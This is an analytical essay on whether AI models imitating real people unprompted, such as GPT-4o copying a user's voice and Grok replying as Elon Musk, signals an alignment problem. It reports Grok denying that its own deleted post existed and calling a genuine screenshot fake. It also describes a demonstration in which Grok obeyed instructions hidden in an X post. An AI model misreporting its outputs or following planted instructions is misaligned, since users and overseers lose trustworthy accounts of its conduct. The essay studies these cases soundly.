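# Unprompted imitation of real people by AI models, and whether it is evidence of an alignment problem

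## What counts as unprompted imitation, and the readings it is used to support

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that, in rare cases during testing, the model answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* (2025) records a July 2025 exchange in which Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, answered a question about Musk and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if Musk were writing.

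Both are cases of unprompted imitation, meaning output in which a model speaks as, or sounds like, a particular real person although no user asked it to. The definition covers imitating a person's voice and speaking in the first person as them. It excludes characters the model invents and assumes nothing about the cause, which is disputed. AI impersonation is usually discussed as a kind of fraud, in which a person chooses the victim and the model follows instructions. Because of cases in which nobody chose a victim, some people argue that impersonation is also a problem of alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend.

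### Training, prompts and personas

A chatbot such as Grok runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, the model learns to predict the next piece of human-made text, or of audio in the case of a voice model, from what came before. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that good prediction requires some understanding of the people who produced the material, so continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires a model of Obama. After pretraining alone, the model can continue a text in the manner of a great many people. If the developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", the model will also continue the assistant's lines, which is enough to make a crude chatbot.

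Post-training turns the predictor into a usable assistant. The developer runs the model on many such dialogues and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. In a voice model, post-training also sets the voice. GPT-4o handles text, images and sound in a single network, so the same network processes the user's speech and produces the model's own.

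The developer, or a business that builds on the model, can also write a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model reads before the user's message. A system prompt may set the tone, rule out topics or name a character for the model to play.

A persona is the character a model speaks as, and the assistant persona is the one the model's developer intends. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more tightly, as the set of traits, values and stylistic habits that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because their values stay the same. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language version of the essay by Marks and colleagues, compares personas to Hamlet. People can discuss Hamlet's motives without believing that he exists, and can likewise discuss a persona's motives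 without attributing them to the network that produces its words.

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines the degree to which a model expresses a persona p as Eₚ(θ; c, x), where θ is the model's weights, c is the system prompt and x is the situation put to the model, typically the user's message. Eₚ is the average of a score sₚ(x, y) over the replies y the model would give, and the score measures how strongly a reply shows p. The average can be low under the ordinary assistant prompt and high when c contains an explicit instruction to express p. If p is "Elon Musk" or "the person now speaking", the formula's inputs are the places to look for the cause of an imitation: the user's message, the system prompt and the weights.

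### Three senses of "unprompted"

In the loosest sense, an imitation is unprompted if the user did not ask for it. This sense is the easiest to check because the user's message is usually on record. The Grok user asked whether there was evidence that Musk had interacted with Epstein, and did not ask Grok to answer as Musk.

A stricter sense requires that the system prompt did not ask for the imitation either. An earlier Grok episode, which involved no impersonation, shows how a system prompt can cause behavior that users did not ask for. In May 2025 Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). If xAI's account is right, the episode also shows that a system prompt can contain instructions the company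 did not want.

Outsiders can check whether an imitation is unprompted in this sense only if they can read the prompt. xAI published Grok's prompt after the May incident. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the company changed the public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", which is quite different from telling it to speak as Musk.

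In the strictest sense, imitation is unprompted only if the developer did not train for it. This sense is also the hardest to define, because training shapes all of a model's output. A voice model can sound human only because its developer trained it on human speech, so no case would qualify if "not trained for" meant "not caused by training". A more useful test is whether the developer's training rewarded the imitation or something close to it.

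GPT-4o is hard to classify under that test. In all of its audio post-training, OpenAI used example replies spoken in the voice of a sample supplied in the system message, never in the user's voice. But the training still rewarded the model for matching a voice in its input, and the input also includes the user's voice.

Grok is a different kind of borderline case. In a July 2025 statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, xAI said that when people asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had built it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic in order to align with the company. Users had not asked for Musk's views. xAI then adjusted the prompts. The statement does not establish which part of the training, if any, taught Grok to treat its owner's opinions as the right ones to give.

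The system prompt or the training can therefore call for an imitation that the user did not request. Someone who has only a screenshot of the question and answer can establish only that the imitation was unprompted in the loosest sense.

### Misuse, malfunction and misalignment

Two published classifications of AI risk supply most of the vocabulary for this argument, and they draw the lines in different places.

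Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the scheme of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They sort risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent:

- Misuse occurs when a user intentionally uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment occurs when the AI system "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent.
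- A mistake is a harmful output whose harmful consequences the system did not know about and the developer did not intend.
- Structural risks arise from the interplay of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single agent at fault.

They add that these areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive".

Shah and colleagues concede that they chose the word "knowingly" for brevity, and their fuller definition drops it. Behaviour is misaligned if the system produces harmful outputs for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, and which must therefore lie in the system or its training. The factor counts if researchers could detect it in the model's internal activity, even if the model cannot state it. In their counterexample, a model jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, which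 nobody mentioned to the model. The joke is a mistake rather than misalignment because the reason for the harm lies outside the system. By this definition, a lending model's bias against minority applicants is misalignment, and so is an assistant's habit of agreeing with whatever the user thinks, although neither requires a plan or hostility.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses three categories of risk: misuse, in which actors deliberately use AI systems to cause harm; malfunctions, in which systems "fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways"; and systemic risks from widespread deployment. It discusses misalignment under malfunctions, in the part on loss of control, next to a part on everyday unreliability such as invented facts. So calling the Grok answer "only a malfunction" does not deny misalignment in the report's terms, but calling it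 "only a mistake", the nearest equivalent in DeepMind's terms, does.

Bengio and colleagues also use the word "misalignment" in both a broad and a narrow sense. Their glossary defines it as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society at large. Their discussion of loss of control uses the narrower sense, in which misaligned systems "have goals" that conflict with what people intend.

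The definitions give different results for the two central cases. The right-hand column is based on the assumption, made for illustration, that an instruction from the developer caused the Grok answer.

| Definition of misalignment | GPT-4o answers in the user's voice | Grok answers as Musk on the developer's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, "knowingly" in its everyday sense | No | No |
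| Shah and colleagues, "intrinsic reasons" | Yes, if it harms someone | Only so far as the answer went beyond what the developer wanted |
| Bengio and colleagues, glossary | Yes, if the model has a standing tendency to do it | Arguably, since the wishes of users and society count too |
| Bengio and colleagues, on loss of control | Only if a goal lies behind it | Only if a goal lies behind it |

Part of the dispute is settled by how people define "misalignment", before anyone looks at evidence. People who reserve the word for systems with goals will not count unprompted imitation as misalignment, while those who use it for any unwanted tendency left by training readily will. The DeepMind definitions of misuse and misalignment also both depend on the developer's intent, so an imitation that the developer wanted is neither, however much users object.

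Even the fuller DeepMind test does not clearly settle whether a slip into the user's voice is a mistake or misalignment. Shah and colleagues give an example of a mistake in which an AI system missed a joke and seriously advised adding glue to pizza. But a failure to recognise sarcasm would seem to arise inside the model too. The slip could be classed with either the glue advice or the flattery.

The label matters because the remedies differ and can conflict. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for aligning artificial general intelligence, meaning future AI agents that are intelligent across the board, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle some approaches would not. A similar conflict arises on a smaller scale with voice imitation. A model that did exactly what its user wanted would never slip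 into that user's voice unasked, but it would also copy a stranger's voice on request.

### A fraud in which misuse is the whole story

*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call that Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, received from an unknown number one morning in May 2026. A man said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed the caller's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. When she finally called her daughter, she learned that her daughter had been at work the whole time. The police are still investigating.

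If the voice was a clone, as reported, the imitation was prompted, because someone chose the daughter, obtained a sample of her speech and told a tool what to produce. The tool did what it was told, so nothing about its own tendencies needs explaining. The obvious precautions all concern what people do. Arshad cites a Consumer Reports assessment of six cloning products, four of which let researchers copy a voice from public audio once they had ticked a box saying they had the legal right to do so. A marketing professor Arshad interviewed recommends that families agree on a code word.

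Both classifications put this kind of case under misuse, and OpenAI makes the same distinction for its own product. The company discusses "adversarial" use of voice generation, such as uploading a clip of someone to make the model speak as them, separately from the unintended copying found in testing.

### The readings

On the misuse reading, AI impersonation is a problem only because people use models to impersonate others. Its best argument is that criminals don't need a model to imitate someone unprompted, because they can ask for a convincing imitation. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. When a model imitates someone without a criminal's involvement, nobody is there to choose a victim or collect the money. On this reading, effort should therefore go into consent checks, restrictions on access and law enforcement.

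On the malfunction reading, the slips are ordinary engineering faults and are not evidence about a model's aims. A model that picks the wrong voice is like one that cites a nonexistent court case, and in both cases the developer finds the fault and adds a check. OpenAI added a classifier that compares the output with the approved voice and stops the output when the two differ. In the company's internal evaluations, it caught every meaningful deviation. VentureBeat reported that Grok's later posts described the Musk answer as a "phrasing error". On this view, the resemblance to a real person makes such a fault unsettling but does not make it a different kind of fault.

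According to the developer-steering reading, the model imitated someone because its developer's instructions or training pushed it to. Ryan Moulton, whom VentureBeat describes as an AI researcher, wondered whether Musk had added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to reply from Musk's viewpoint. The reading could hold even without such a line. If a company's training and prompts lead a chatbot to look up its owner's opinions and adopt them, the company has already caused most of the imitation, and speaking as the owner in the first person is a small further step. On this reading, the company is responsible, and it can change the prompt or the training.

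The alignment reading comes in two forms. The weak form is that some impersonation comes from the model's own learned tendencies, so stopping bad users would not prevent it. The argument starts from pretraining, which Marks and colleagues describe as teaching a model to simulate many characters, including real people. Post-training then makes the assistant persona by far the most likely, but does not necessarily remove the others. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this with measurements of persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. In the open model OLMo-3, these directions were present within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and post-training changed how the traits were expressed without erasing the directions. The paper covers four traits and no individual people, so it bears on impersonation only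 by analogy.

The weak form attributes no aims to the model. It requires only an unwanted tendency that comes from the model or its training, like the tendency to agree with users. It is consistent with fraudsters causing nearly all the harm and with each unprompted imitation being an engineering fault, but not with the misuse reading's claim that the problem is only misuse.

The strong form holds that such slips show the assistant's character is not firmly fixed, so a more capable model could act on aims its developer did not choose. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes the underlying worry that, if post-training builds the assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas, the assistant inherits whatever values those fragments carry and may end up with a mix of values nobody intended. Speaking in someone else's voice would then be a sign that one of these fragments was affecting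 the assistant's output. A fragment's values could affect its behavior in the same way, which would matter far more in a system that carries out long tasks without supervision.

The unchosen aims could belong to another persona that temporarily displaces the assistant, which is the possibility that imitation of a real person suggests. Or they could belong to the network itself, apart from any character it plays. Anthropic treats it as an open question whether post-training gives models goals of this second kind, beyond producing plausible text.

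## Voice models that slip into the user's voice

The GPT-4o case is the better documented of the two central cases, because OpenAI built the model, found the fault itself, published an example and described its response. Its account is in section 3.3.1 of the system card, which covers what OpenAI calls "unauthorized voice generation".

Besides the adversarial uses already mentioned, OpenAI describes voice generation in which nobody means harm. One example is the normal operation of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to GPT-4o aloud. Another is the fault itself, the "rare instances" in testing when the model slipped into the user's voice. The misuse reading, taken literally, doesn't cover those instances.

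The company published one recording. According to its caption, the model bursts out with "No!" and then starts to continue the sentence in a voice like that of the red teamer, an outside tester who looks for faults before release. The caption leaves it unclear whether the model was giving its own answer in the wrong voice or had stopped answering and begun to speak the tester's side of the conversation. One short clip can't show which of these was usual.

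It can't show how often slips happened either. More than 100 red teamers tested successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. Ten started with single exchanges on early versions, and in the last phase 65 held real-time conversations with the final candidates through the iPhone app. OpenAI does not say how many conversations they had, how many contained a slip or which versions slipped. "Rare" could mean one conversation in fifty or one in fifty thousand, and the released version may have slipped less often than the early ones or just as often.

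In a footnote to the web version of the card, OpenAI reports that some of the instances correlated with short, often inaudible messages from the user, such as those produced when people use hands-free mode while driving or when they cough. It adds that spoken conversations need more turns than typed ones, and that those turns are more often cut short or malformed.

The fault is also easy to overlook. In most of its audio tests, OpenAI scored only the text of the replies, and a transcript doesn't show that a reply was in the wrong voice. The company lists an unexpected voice among the problems this scoring can miss, so it needed a separate tool that analyzes the audio to detect the wrong voice.

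### How a model comes to continue a voice

Older voice assistants could hardly make this mistake. As Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues explain in *Moshi* (2024), they usually used a speech recogniser to turn the user's words into text, a language model to write an answer, and a speech synthesiser to read it out. The language model and synthesiser never received the user's voice, so they could not copy it. But this design was slow and lost the user's tone and emotion. A single network that takes in and produces sound avoids both problems, but it also receives the user's voice.

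Moshi, which the Paris laboratory Kyutai released openly in 2024, is a voice model of this newer type. Kyutai describes how it works in much more detail than OpenAI's card does for GPT-4o, so Moshi is the better model for following the process.

An encoder first turns sound into tokens, which are entries in fixed numbered lists. Kyutai's encoder, Mimi, cuts speech into 80-millisecond frames, and Moshi represents each frame by eight tokens. One, the semantic token, mostly carries what the speaker is saying. The other seven, the acoustic tokens, carry how it sounds, including the voice and the recording conditions.

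The network then treats these tokens much as a chatbot treats pieces of text. At each step it estimates

p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far, and a random draw weighted by those probabilities settles which one comes next. No term in the formula stands for the speaker. The voice is a regularity in the tokens, and the network has to infer it from the context, just as it infers the language or the topic.

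Pretraining strongly pushes a voice model to continue the current speaker's voice. Kyutai pretrained its model on 7 million hours of audio, with everyone in a recording combined into a single stream. Whoever is speaking in such a recording will almost certainly still be speaking 80 milliseconds later, so a model that did not carry the voice forward would predict the acoustic tokens badly. This is the audio version of a more general argument that models trained on what people produce learn to imitate people.

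Before anyone put speech models into chatbots, researchers were building them to continue a recording in the speaker's voice. Zalán Borsos and colleagues presented one such model, AudioLM, in 2022. A year earlier, comparable systems had produced short sentences in a single speaker's voice. Défossez and colleagues credit AudioLM with meaningful continuations lasting dozens of seconds, in arbitrary voices and recording conditions, because it modelled acoustic tokens as well as semantic ones. Keeping the speaker's voice counted as a success for AudioLM, but a voice assistant with the same ability has at least two voices in its context and should continue only its own.

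A simplified formula shows what post-training has to achieve:

p(next sound | context) = Σᵥ p(v | context) · p(next sound | v, context).

Here v runs over the voices that might plausibly speak next. After pretraining alone, the model gives the user's voice a large share of the probability when the user has just been talking. Post-training has to move nearly all of that share to the assistant's voice on the assistant's turns. It can do this without removing the model's ability to produce other voices, and if a small share is left for the user's voice, random draws will occasionally land on it. Once a few frames have come out in the wrong voice, they become part of the context and make more of the same likely, so a slip would tend to last for a phrase or a sentence.

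The argument assumes that the network still holds usable information about the user's voice when it answers, and there is direct evidence for this in two models. *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) applied a speaker-recognition network to the internal activity of Moshi and a similar system, SALM-Duplex. Speakers could be identified from this activity, and within a few turns of dialogue both systems fell into the range that the study classes as low privacy. The study was about data protection and did not look for imitation, but it shows that information that could be used to imitate the user's voice is present throughout a conversation, at least in those two models.

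OpenAI's footnote about coughs and inaudible messages fits this account well. A complete question followed by a pause is a strong cue that the assistant speaks next. A cough or half a sentence is a much weaker cue, and in ordinary recordings half a sentence is most likely to be followed by the other half, in the same voice. However, OpenAI reports only a correlation, and only for some of the instances, and nobody has tested this explanation on GPT-4o.

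### Preset voices and a classifier

OpenAI's first safeguard is to post-train the model on example replies in preset voices, which the company created with voice actors. In the formula, this raises the share of the preset voice, but evidently not to 1, because OpenAI states that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model".

The other safeguard is the classifier that blocks output in the wrong voice. It runs separately from GPT-4o while the model is talking, and a mismatch ends the conversation. OpenAI reports the classifier's recall (the share of real deviations it catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are real).

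| Language of conversation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages (a sample across roughly the 20 most spoken) | 0.95 | 1.0 |

A recall of 1.0 means the classifier missed no slips in the test, but the strength of that evidence depends on the size of the test. If the classifier misses a fraction p of all slips, the chance that it misses none in n independent examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a perfect result 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A perfect score on 100 examples is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, on 1,000 examples with 0.3%, and on 10,000 with 0.03%. OpenAI's card doesn't report n, so we can't calculate a bound from it.

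The rule also depends on the test examples resembling the slips that occur in use. OpenAI's examples included speech in its other preset voices, various human recordings, and clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt. Only the clips in the last group are slips of this kind, and the card does not give their number. OpenAI claims that the classifier catches all "meaningful" deviations but does not say which deviations count as meaningful. A slip into the voice of a user who sounds much like the preset voice would probably be the hardest to detect, and might not count as meaningful.

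Precision in a test may not match precision in a product, because it depends on how common slips are. Suppose half of the test conversations contained a slip. A precision of 0.96 would then imply a false alarm in about 4% of the normal conversations. If the same classifier ran on 1,000 conversations, only one of which contained a slip, it would raise about 43 alarms, and 42 of them would be false. Users probably wouldn't tolerate a product that wrongly disconnected one conversation in 25, so the real false-alarm rate is presumably far lower, but we can't confirm that from the precision figure. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may disconnect more conversations than necessary when people speak languages other than English.

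The share of replies in which users hear a slip is the rate at which the model slips multiplied by the share of slips the classifier misses. For example, if one reply in 10,000 slipped and the classifier missed 0.3% of slips, about one reply in 3.3 million would get through. These figures are invented, and OpenAI published neither of the real ones in the card. OpenAI judges the remaining risk to be "minimal", which is plausible because even a mediocre classifier would make a rare fault much rarer. But that judgement applies to the product with the classifier attached. Filtering the output doesn't change the model's own tendency to slip, which matters more to whether the slips are evidence of an alignment problem than it does to users.

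### A hundred hours of Moshi

Kyutai did publish a count. It also trained its model differently, in a way that bears on what the count means.

After the single-stream pretraining, Kyutai gave Moshi two streams of audio, one for its own speech and one for the other party's. Kyutai trained it first on pretraining audio artificially split by speaker, then on 2,000 hours of telephone calls with each side on its own channel, and finally on more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation. In the synthetic conversations, Moshi's side was always in the voice of a single actor, who had recorded monologues in more than 70 speaking styles, while the other side's voice changed at random between examples. Copying the other party was therefore never the right prediction for Moshi's stream. The separate streams also let the network distinguish its own speech from the user's, even when turns don't start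 or end cleanly or the user coughs.

To test the result, Défossez and colleagues generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second, synthetic speaker. They ran each of Moshi's segments through a speaker verification model, which turns recordings into lists of numbers that are similar when the voice is the same. They compared each segment with Moshi's first segment in the conversation and with the other speaker's first segment. They left out segments that started in the first 15 seconds to avoid counting the reference segment.

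Of 10,382 segments, 10,249 were closer to Moshi's own reference and 133, or 1.3%, were closer to the other speaker's. If the segments are independent, chance would move this figure only between about 1.1% and 1.5%, and a conversation with 20 such segments would have about a 23% chance (1 − 0.987²⁰) of containing at least one closer to the other speaker. But slips may well cluster, since one phrase in the wrong voice makes another more likely. In that case, fewer conversations would be affected, but each of those would contain more slips.

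The test records which of two reference voices a segment is closer to, but not how close, so this result doesn't show that Moshi mimicked its users in a quarter of conversations. A segment that scores 0.41 against the other speaker and 0.40 against Moshi counts the same as one that scores 0.90 and 0.20, though only the second would sound like an imitation to a listener. Moshi can also whisper, shout or talk like a pirate, and a segment in an unusual style may be far from its calm opening line without resembling anyone else. A useful control would be to run the same test on recordings of two people talking, since people cannot slip into each other's voices. If 1% of their segments were also matched to the wrong speaker, most of Moshi's 1.3% would be measurement error.

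The test could also miss short slips, because half a second inside a long segment would hardly change the segment's score. The other speaker was synthetic, so the count is little evidence of what happens with coughing, traffic noise or a bad connection, the conditions highlighted in OpenAI's footnote.

Défossez and colleagues conclude that a consistent voice in the final stage of training is enough to "guarantee almost surely" that Moshi uses no other. That is strong wording for a result of 98.7%, although it may be about right if most of the remainder is measurement error. They also report no drift over time. For segments that started between 20 and 45 seconds into the conversation, the share closer to Moshi's own voice was 98.4%, 99.2%, 99.1%, 99.2% and 99.3% in five successive windows.

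Those windows contain 10,051 of the segments and, calculating from the rounded percentages, about 97 of the 133 that landed on the wrong side. If both sets of figures describe the same data, about 36 of the other 331 segments, which started after the windows or just before them, also landed on the wrong side, a rate of roughly 11%. This may have a mundane cause, such as very short segments. But the finding of no drift covers less than half a minute of conversation, and users talk for longer than that.

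Kyutai also tested whether its models reproduce recordings from the training data, which would copy the speaker's voice as well as the words. Without a prompt, the pretrained model generated an exact copy of the most frequently repeated 16-second segment in 0.13% to 0.19% of attempts at ordinary settings. Removing duplicates from the training data reduced that rate to zero.

### Longer conversations and later models

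Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, tested Moshi and three newer models, all full-duplex, meaning they can listen and speak at the same time. Each model had 90 conversations of up to ten minutes with a simulated user, a language model with a synthetic voice. For each later minute, the researchers measured how similar the model's voice was to its voice in the first minute of the conversation, on a scale where 1 is identical.

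| Model | Similarity in the second minute | Similarity in the last minute with enough data | Conversations behind the last figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.73 (tenth minute) | 27 |
| Moshi | 0.68 | 0.56 (ninth minute) | 11 |
| PersonaPlex | 0.73 | 0.28 (tenth minute) | 49 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 0.82 | 0.23 (tenth minute) | 12 |

The last figures for Moshi and Raon-SpeechChat come from few conversations, because by then many had ended or contained too little speech to score. But Moshi's similarity had already fallen to 0.64 in the fifth minute, across 58 conversations. So Moshi's voice does drift over several minutes, a timescale Kyutai's table did not cover.

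This drift may not be towards the user, because Kim and colleagues compared each model's voice with its own earlier voice, not with the simulated user's, and so measured change in any direction. In the two worst cases, the speech itself seems to have been deteriorating. By the tenth minute, a speech-recognition transcript of PersonaPlex had a word error rate of 98% against the text the model was supposed to be speaking, and its average score for conversation quality had dropped from 4.9 to 1.1 out of 5. Noise and mumbling would also score low when compared with a clear sample of the earlier voice. These results support malfunction as the explanation for voice drift more than any explanation that involves another person's identity.

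These results are some evidence of how firmly training fixes a voice. PersonaPlex keeps only the last four minutes of a conversation in memory, and its similarity score starts to fall steeply at about the time the opening minutes drop out, though that may be a coincidence. Stronger evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who retrained the models on ten-minute conversations, using each model's own good behaviour in short sessions as the target. For PersonaPlex, similarity in minutes eight to ten rose from 0.34 to 0.53, but it fell to 0.16 when the conversation ran to twenty minutes, twice the training length. A version that also compressed everything older than about ten seconds into brief summaries held at 0.58. The voice was stable under conditions like those in training but not outside them, and GPT-4o's slips fit the same pattern if malformed turns triggered them.

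The simulated user in the main experiment was unusually polite and never interrupted the model. The researchers repeated the evaluation with GPT-Live-1, a commercial voice model, playing a user who interrupted, and their findings largely held.

Voice models can also stop following other instructions about how to speak. *Style Amnesia* (2025) tested whether several models, including GPT-4o, could maintain an instructed emotion, accent, volume or speed, and found that they tended to lose the style over several turns. Gemini Live, Google's voice assistant, was an exception for Indian English, an accent it maintained consistently. An instructed style is much less specific than a speaker's identity, so this is a related fault rather than another instance of slipping into the user's voice.

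A later experiment bears more directly on whether hearing speech can change a model's voice. Chen (2026), in *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker*, used an open model from Alibaba. Its "Thinker" takes in the user's input and writes the reply, and its "Talker" turns the Thinker's text and internal activity into speech. This design might still allow copying, since the Thinker's activity could carry traces of the user's voice. Chen added two new voices to the model, one Chinese and one English, from about 23 minutes of recordings of each speaker, and then asked it 20 questions in each language. It answered typed questions and spoken Chinese questions in the new voices (a similarity of 0.98).

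Chen found that when questions were spoken in English, the English voice drifted towards the Chinese speaker's, and its similarity to the voice used to answer typed questions fell from 0.995 to 0.81. Spoken input had moved the voice towards that of a real person nobody had asked for, but that person was a speaker from the training data, not the user. Chen attributes the drift to training with only one speaker per language, which led the model to tie the voice more to the prompt's language than to the label meant to select it. Chen recommends training on at least two speakers of each gender in every language, so that language alone no longer determines the voice.

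## Grok answering as Elon Musk

OpenAI itself found and described the GPT-4o fault. xAI published explanations of other Grok faults on July 12 and July 15, 2025, but neither mentions the answer about Epstein. The evidence for this case is therefore what users and journalists saved from a public thread. It shows what Grok posted, but not what caused it.

### The exchange of July 6, 2025

X users can ask Grok a question by tagging @grok in a post, and it answers in a public reply, often under 450 characters long. Early on Sunday, July 6, the user @dodgemyspells asked Grok whether there was evidence that Musk had interacted with Epstein. Sauertieg writes in *Elon Musk Seemingly Caught Editing Grok AI Answers* that this user had noticed Grok seemed to be answering questions differently than it had a few days before.

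Grok's reply began "Yes, limited evidence exists: I visited Epstein's NYC home once briefly". It described a visit of about 30 minutes, made out of curiosity, and mentioned "my ex-wife". According to the reply, the speaker had seen nothing inappropriate, had turned down invitations to Epstein's island and had never been accused of wrongdoing. It ended by denying any acquaintance with Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell "beyond a photobomb". Whether these claims are accurate about Musk is a separate question.

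The reply's odd wording may help explain the mistake. It opens as an outsider would when summing up evidence about somebody else. After the colon it switches to the first person and continues that way, with "I", "my", "I've" and finally "Deny", where a summary about Musk would have "Denies", so the mistake is more than one stray pronoun. But the reply doesn't try to imitate Musk's style, and with "I" changed to "Musk" throughout, it would read like an ordinary Grok answer.

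In a follow-up, Grok apologized "for the slip" and said it was an AI made by xAI, "not Elon". VentureBeat quotes a second explanation, that the answer contained a "phrasing error". The original answer disappeared from X almost a day after it appeared. Nobody has said publicly who or what removed it.

Grok then began denying that the answer had ever existed. It told one user that a screenshot of it was fake, another that the image was manipulated because "I don't respond in first person as Elon", and a third that it was not lying. The denials failed mainly because the journalist Kat Tenbarge, who writes Spitfire News, had made a screen recording of the original post. Tenbarge posted about the denials on the social network Bluesky at 8:31 p.m. New York time on Sunday, so the answer, the apology, the deletion and at least the first denials all happened within about a day.

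Ars Technica's *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* offers some corroboration, mentioning that NBC News had also noted the deleted post. Grok's apology is also evidence, since it makes sense only if there was a slip in the thread to apologize for.

### Why Grok's own explanations are weak evidence

Within a day, Grok had called the answer a slip and then said it was fabricated. The recording shows that the answer was real, but the apology is little help in finding the cause.

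When a user asks @grok why it wrote something, the model generates a new reply from its instructions, the thread and whatever its searches return. None of these includes a record of the computation that produced the earlier post, so the model can only give an explanation that sounds likely. While the first-person answer was visible in the thread, "slip" was a likely explanation. Once the answer was gone and users were showing Grok a screenshot of it, "fake" became likely, because people do forge screenshots. This is a reconstruction, but it would explain why Grok changed its story even if no one at xAI told it to lie.

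In *No Grok No*, an essay written that week, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a model's statements about itself are unreliable because the model doesn't have the information. Another example followed two days after the Epstein answer, when Grok praised Hitler in a series of posts. Czopek reports that Grok blamed the posts on "an earlier model iteration". But in its July 12 explanation, which the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, xAI said the cause was an update to the software around the bot and was independent of the underlying language model.

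Tenbarge concludes from the denials that chatbots give the companies behind them a way to rewrite history. The denials could have misled people, and the deletion made them harder to refute, but there is no evidence that xAI intended them.

Asking Grok to repeat its system prompt gives better evidence than asking it why it did something. The prompt is part of the model's input, so the model can copy it out, and a reader can compare that copy with others.

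### Whether the answer was unprompted

The visible question did not ask Grok to speak as Musk, so the answer was unprompted in the loosest sense, with one small reservation. Mowshowitz warns that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, which a screenshot would not show. Other people's posts can also carry instructions. Willison, in *14 posts tagged "grok"*, describes a February 2025 demonstration in which Fabian Stelzer posted instructions on X, written in ornamental characters next to a made-up keyword. When someone gave Grok 3 the keyword, it found the post through search and followed the instructions, replying with a haiku. No one has produced evidence of such a trick in the Epstein thread, but ruling it out would require the raw text of the question and of everything Grok retrieved.

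The larger uncertainty is whether Grok's system prompt instructed it to imitate Musk. VentureBeat reported that prompts xAI had published included an instruction to "directly draw from and emulate Elon's public statements and style for accuracy and authenticity", and suggested that this might explain the answer. If that instruction was in Grok's system prompt on July 6, the answer was unprompted only in the loosest sense.

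But VentureBeat does not say which file or product the line came from, or give its date. The product matters because the public @grok account and the private Grok chat are set up differently and, as Mowshowitz notes, produce quite different answers. The date matters because Diego Pasini, who appeared to work at xAI, had announced the publication of the prompts with the words "We pushed the system prompt earlier today". This shows when xAI published a text, but not when @grok began to use it.

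Other people who went through Grok's July prompts quote different lines. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports on the changes in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, with help from Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI education group CivAI. The article quotes the new line about "politically incorrect" claims and another telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and Czopek quotes the same two. Neither mentions an instruction to emulate Musk, which would have been the most newsworthy line in the prompt.

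The line from VentureBeat therefore remains unconfirmed. In principle it is easy to check, because xAI keeps its published prompts on GitHub, which stores every past version of a file with its date. A version containing the line would show when xAI published it and for which product. If there is no such version, VentureBeat was mistaken about the published prompts, but the line could still have been in the live prompt. xAI later blamed the Hitler posts partly on an instruction that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found this text nowhere in the history of the published prompts, and pointed out that xAI updated the repository by hand.

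Even the date of the known changes is uncertain. Hansen dates them to Monday, July 7, the day after the Epstein answer, while Czopek dates them to the July 4 weekend. Wyatt Walls, whom Mowshowitz quotes, described a much larger change made two days before the Hitler posts became news, which would be around the time of the Epstein answer. That change removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and web search results.

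xAI's explanation of July 12 can't fill the gap. The company said that a software update had accidentally added a set of old instructions to the prompt, including one to reply "just like a human". An instruction like that might well encourage a chatbot to talk about its life in the first person. But the update took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, well over a day after the Epstein answer, and none of the added lines mentions Musk.

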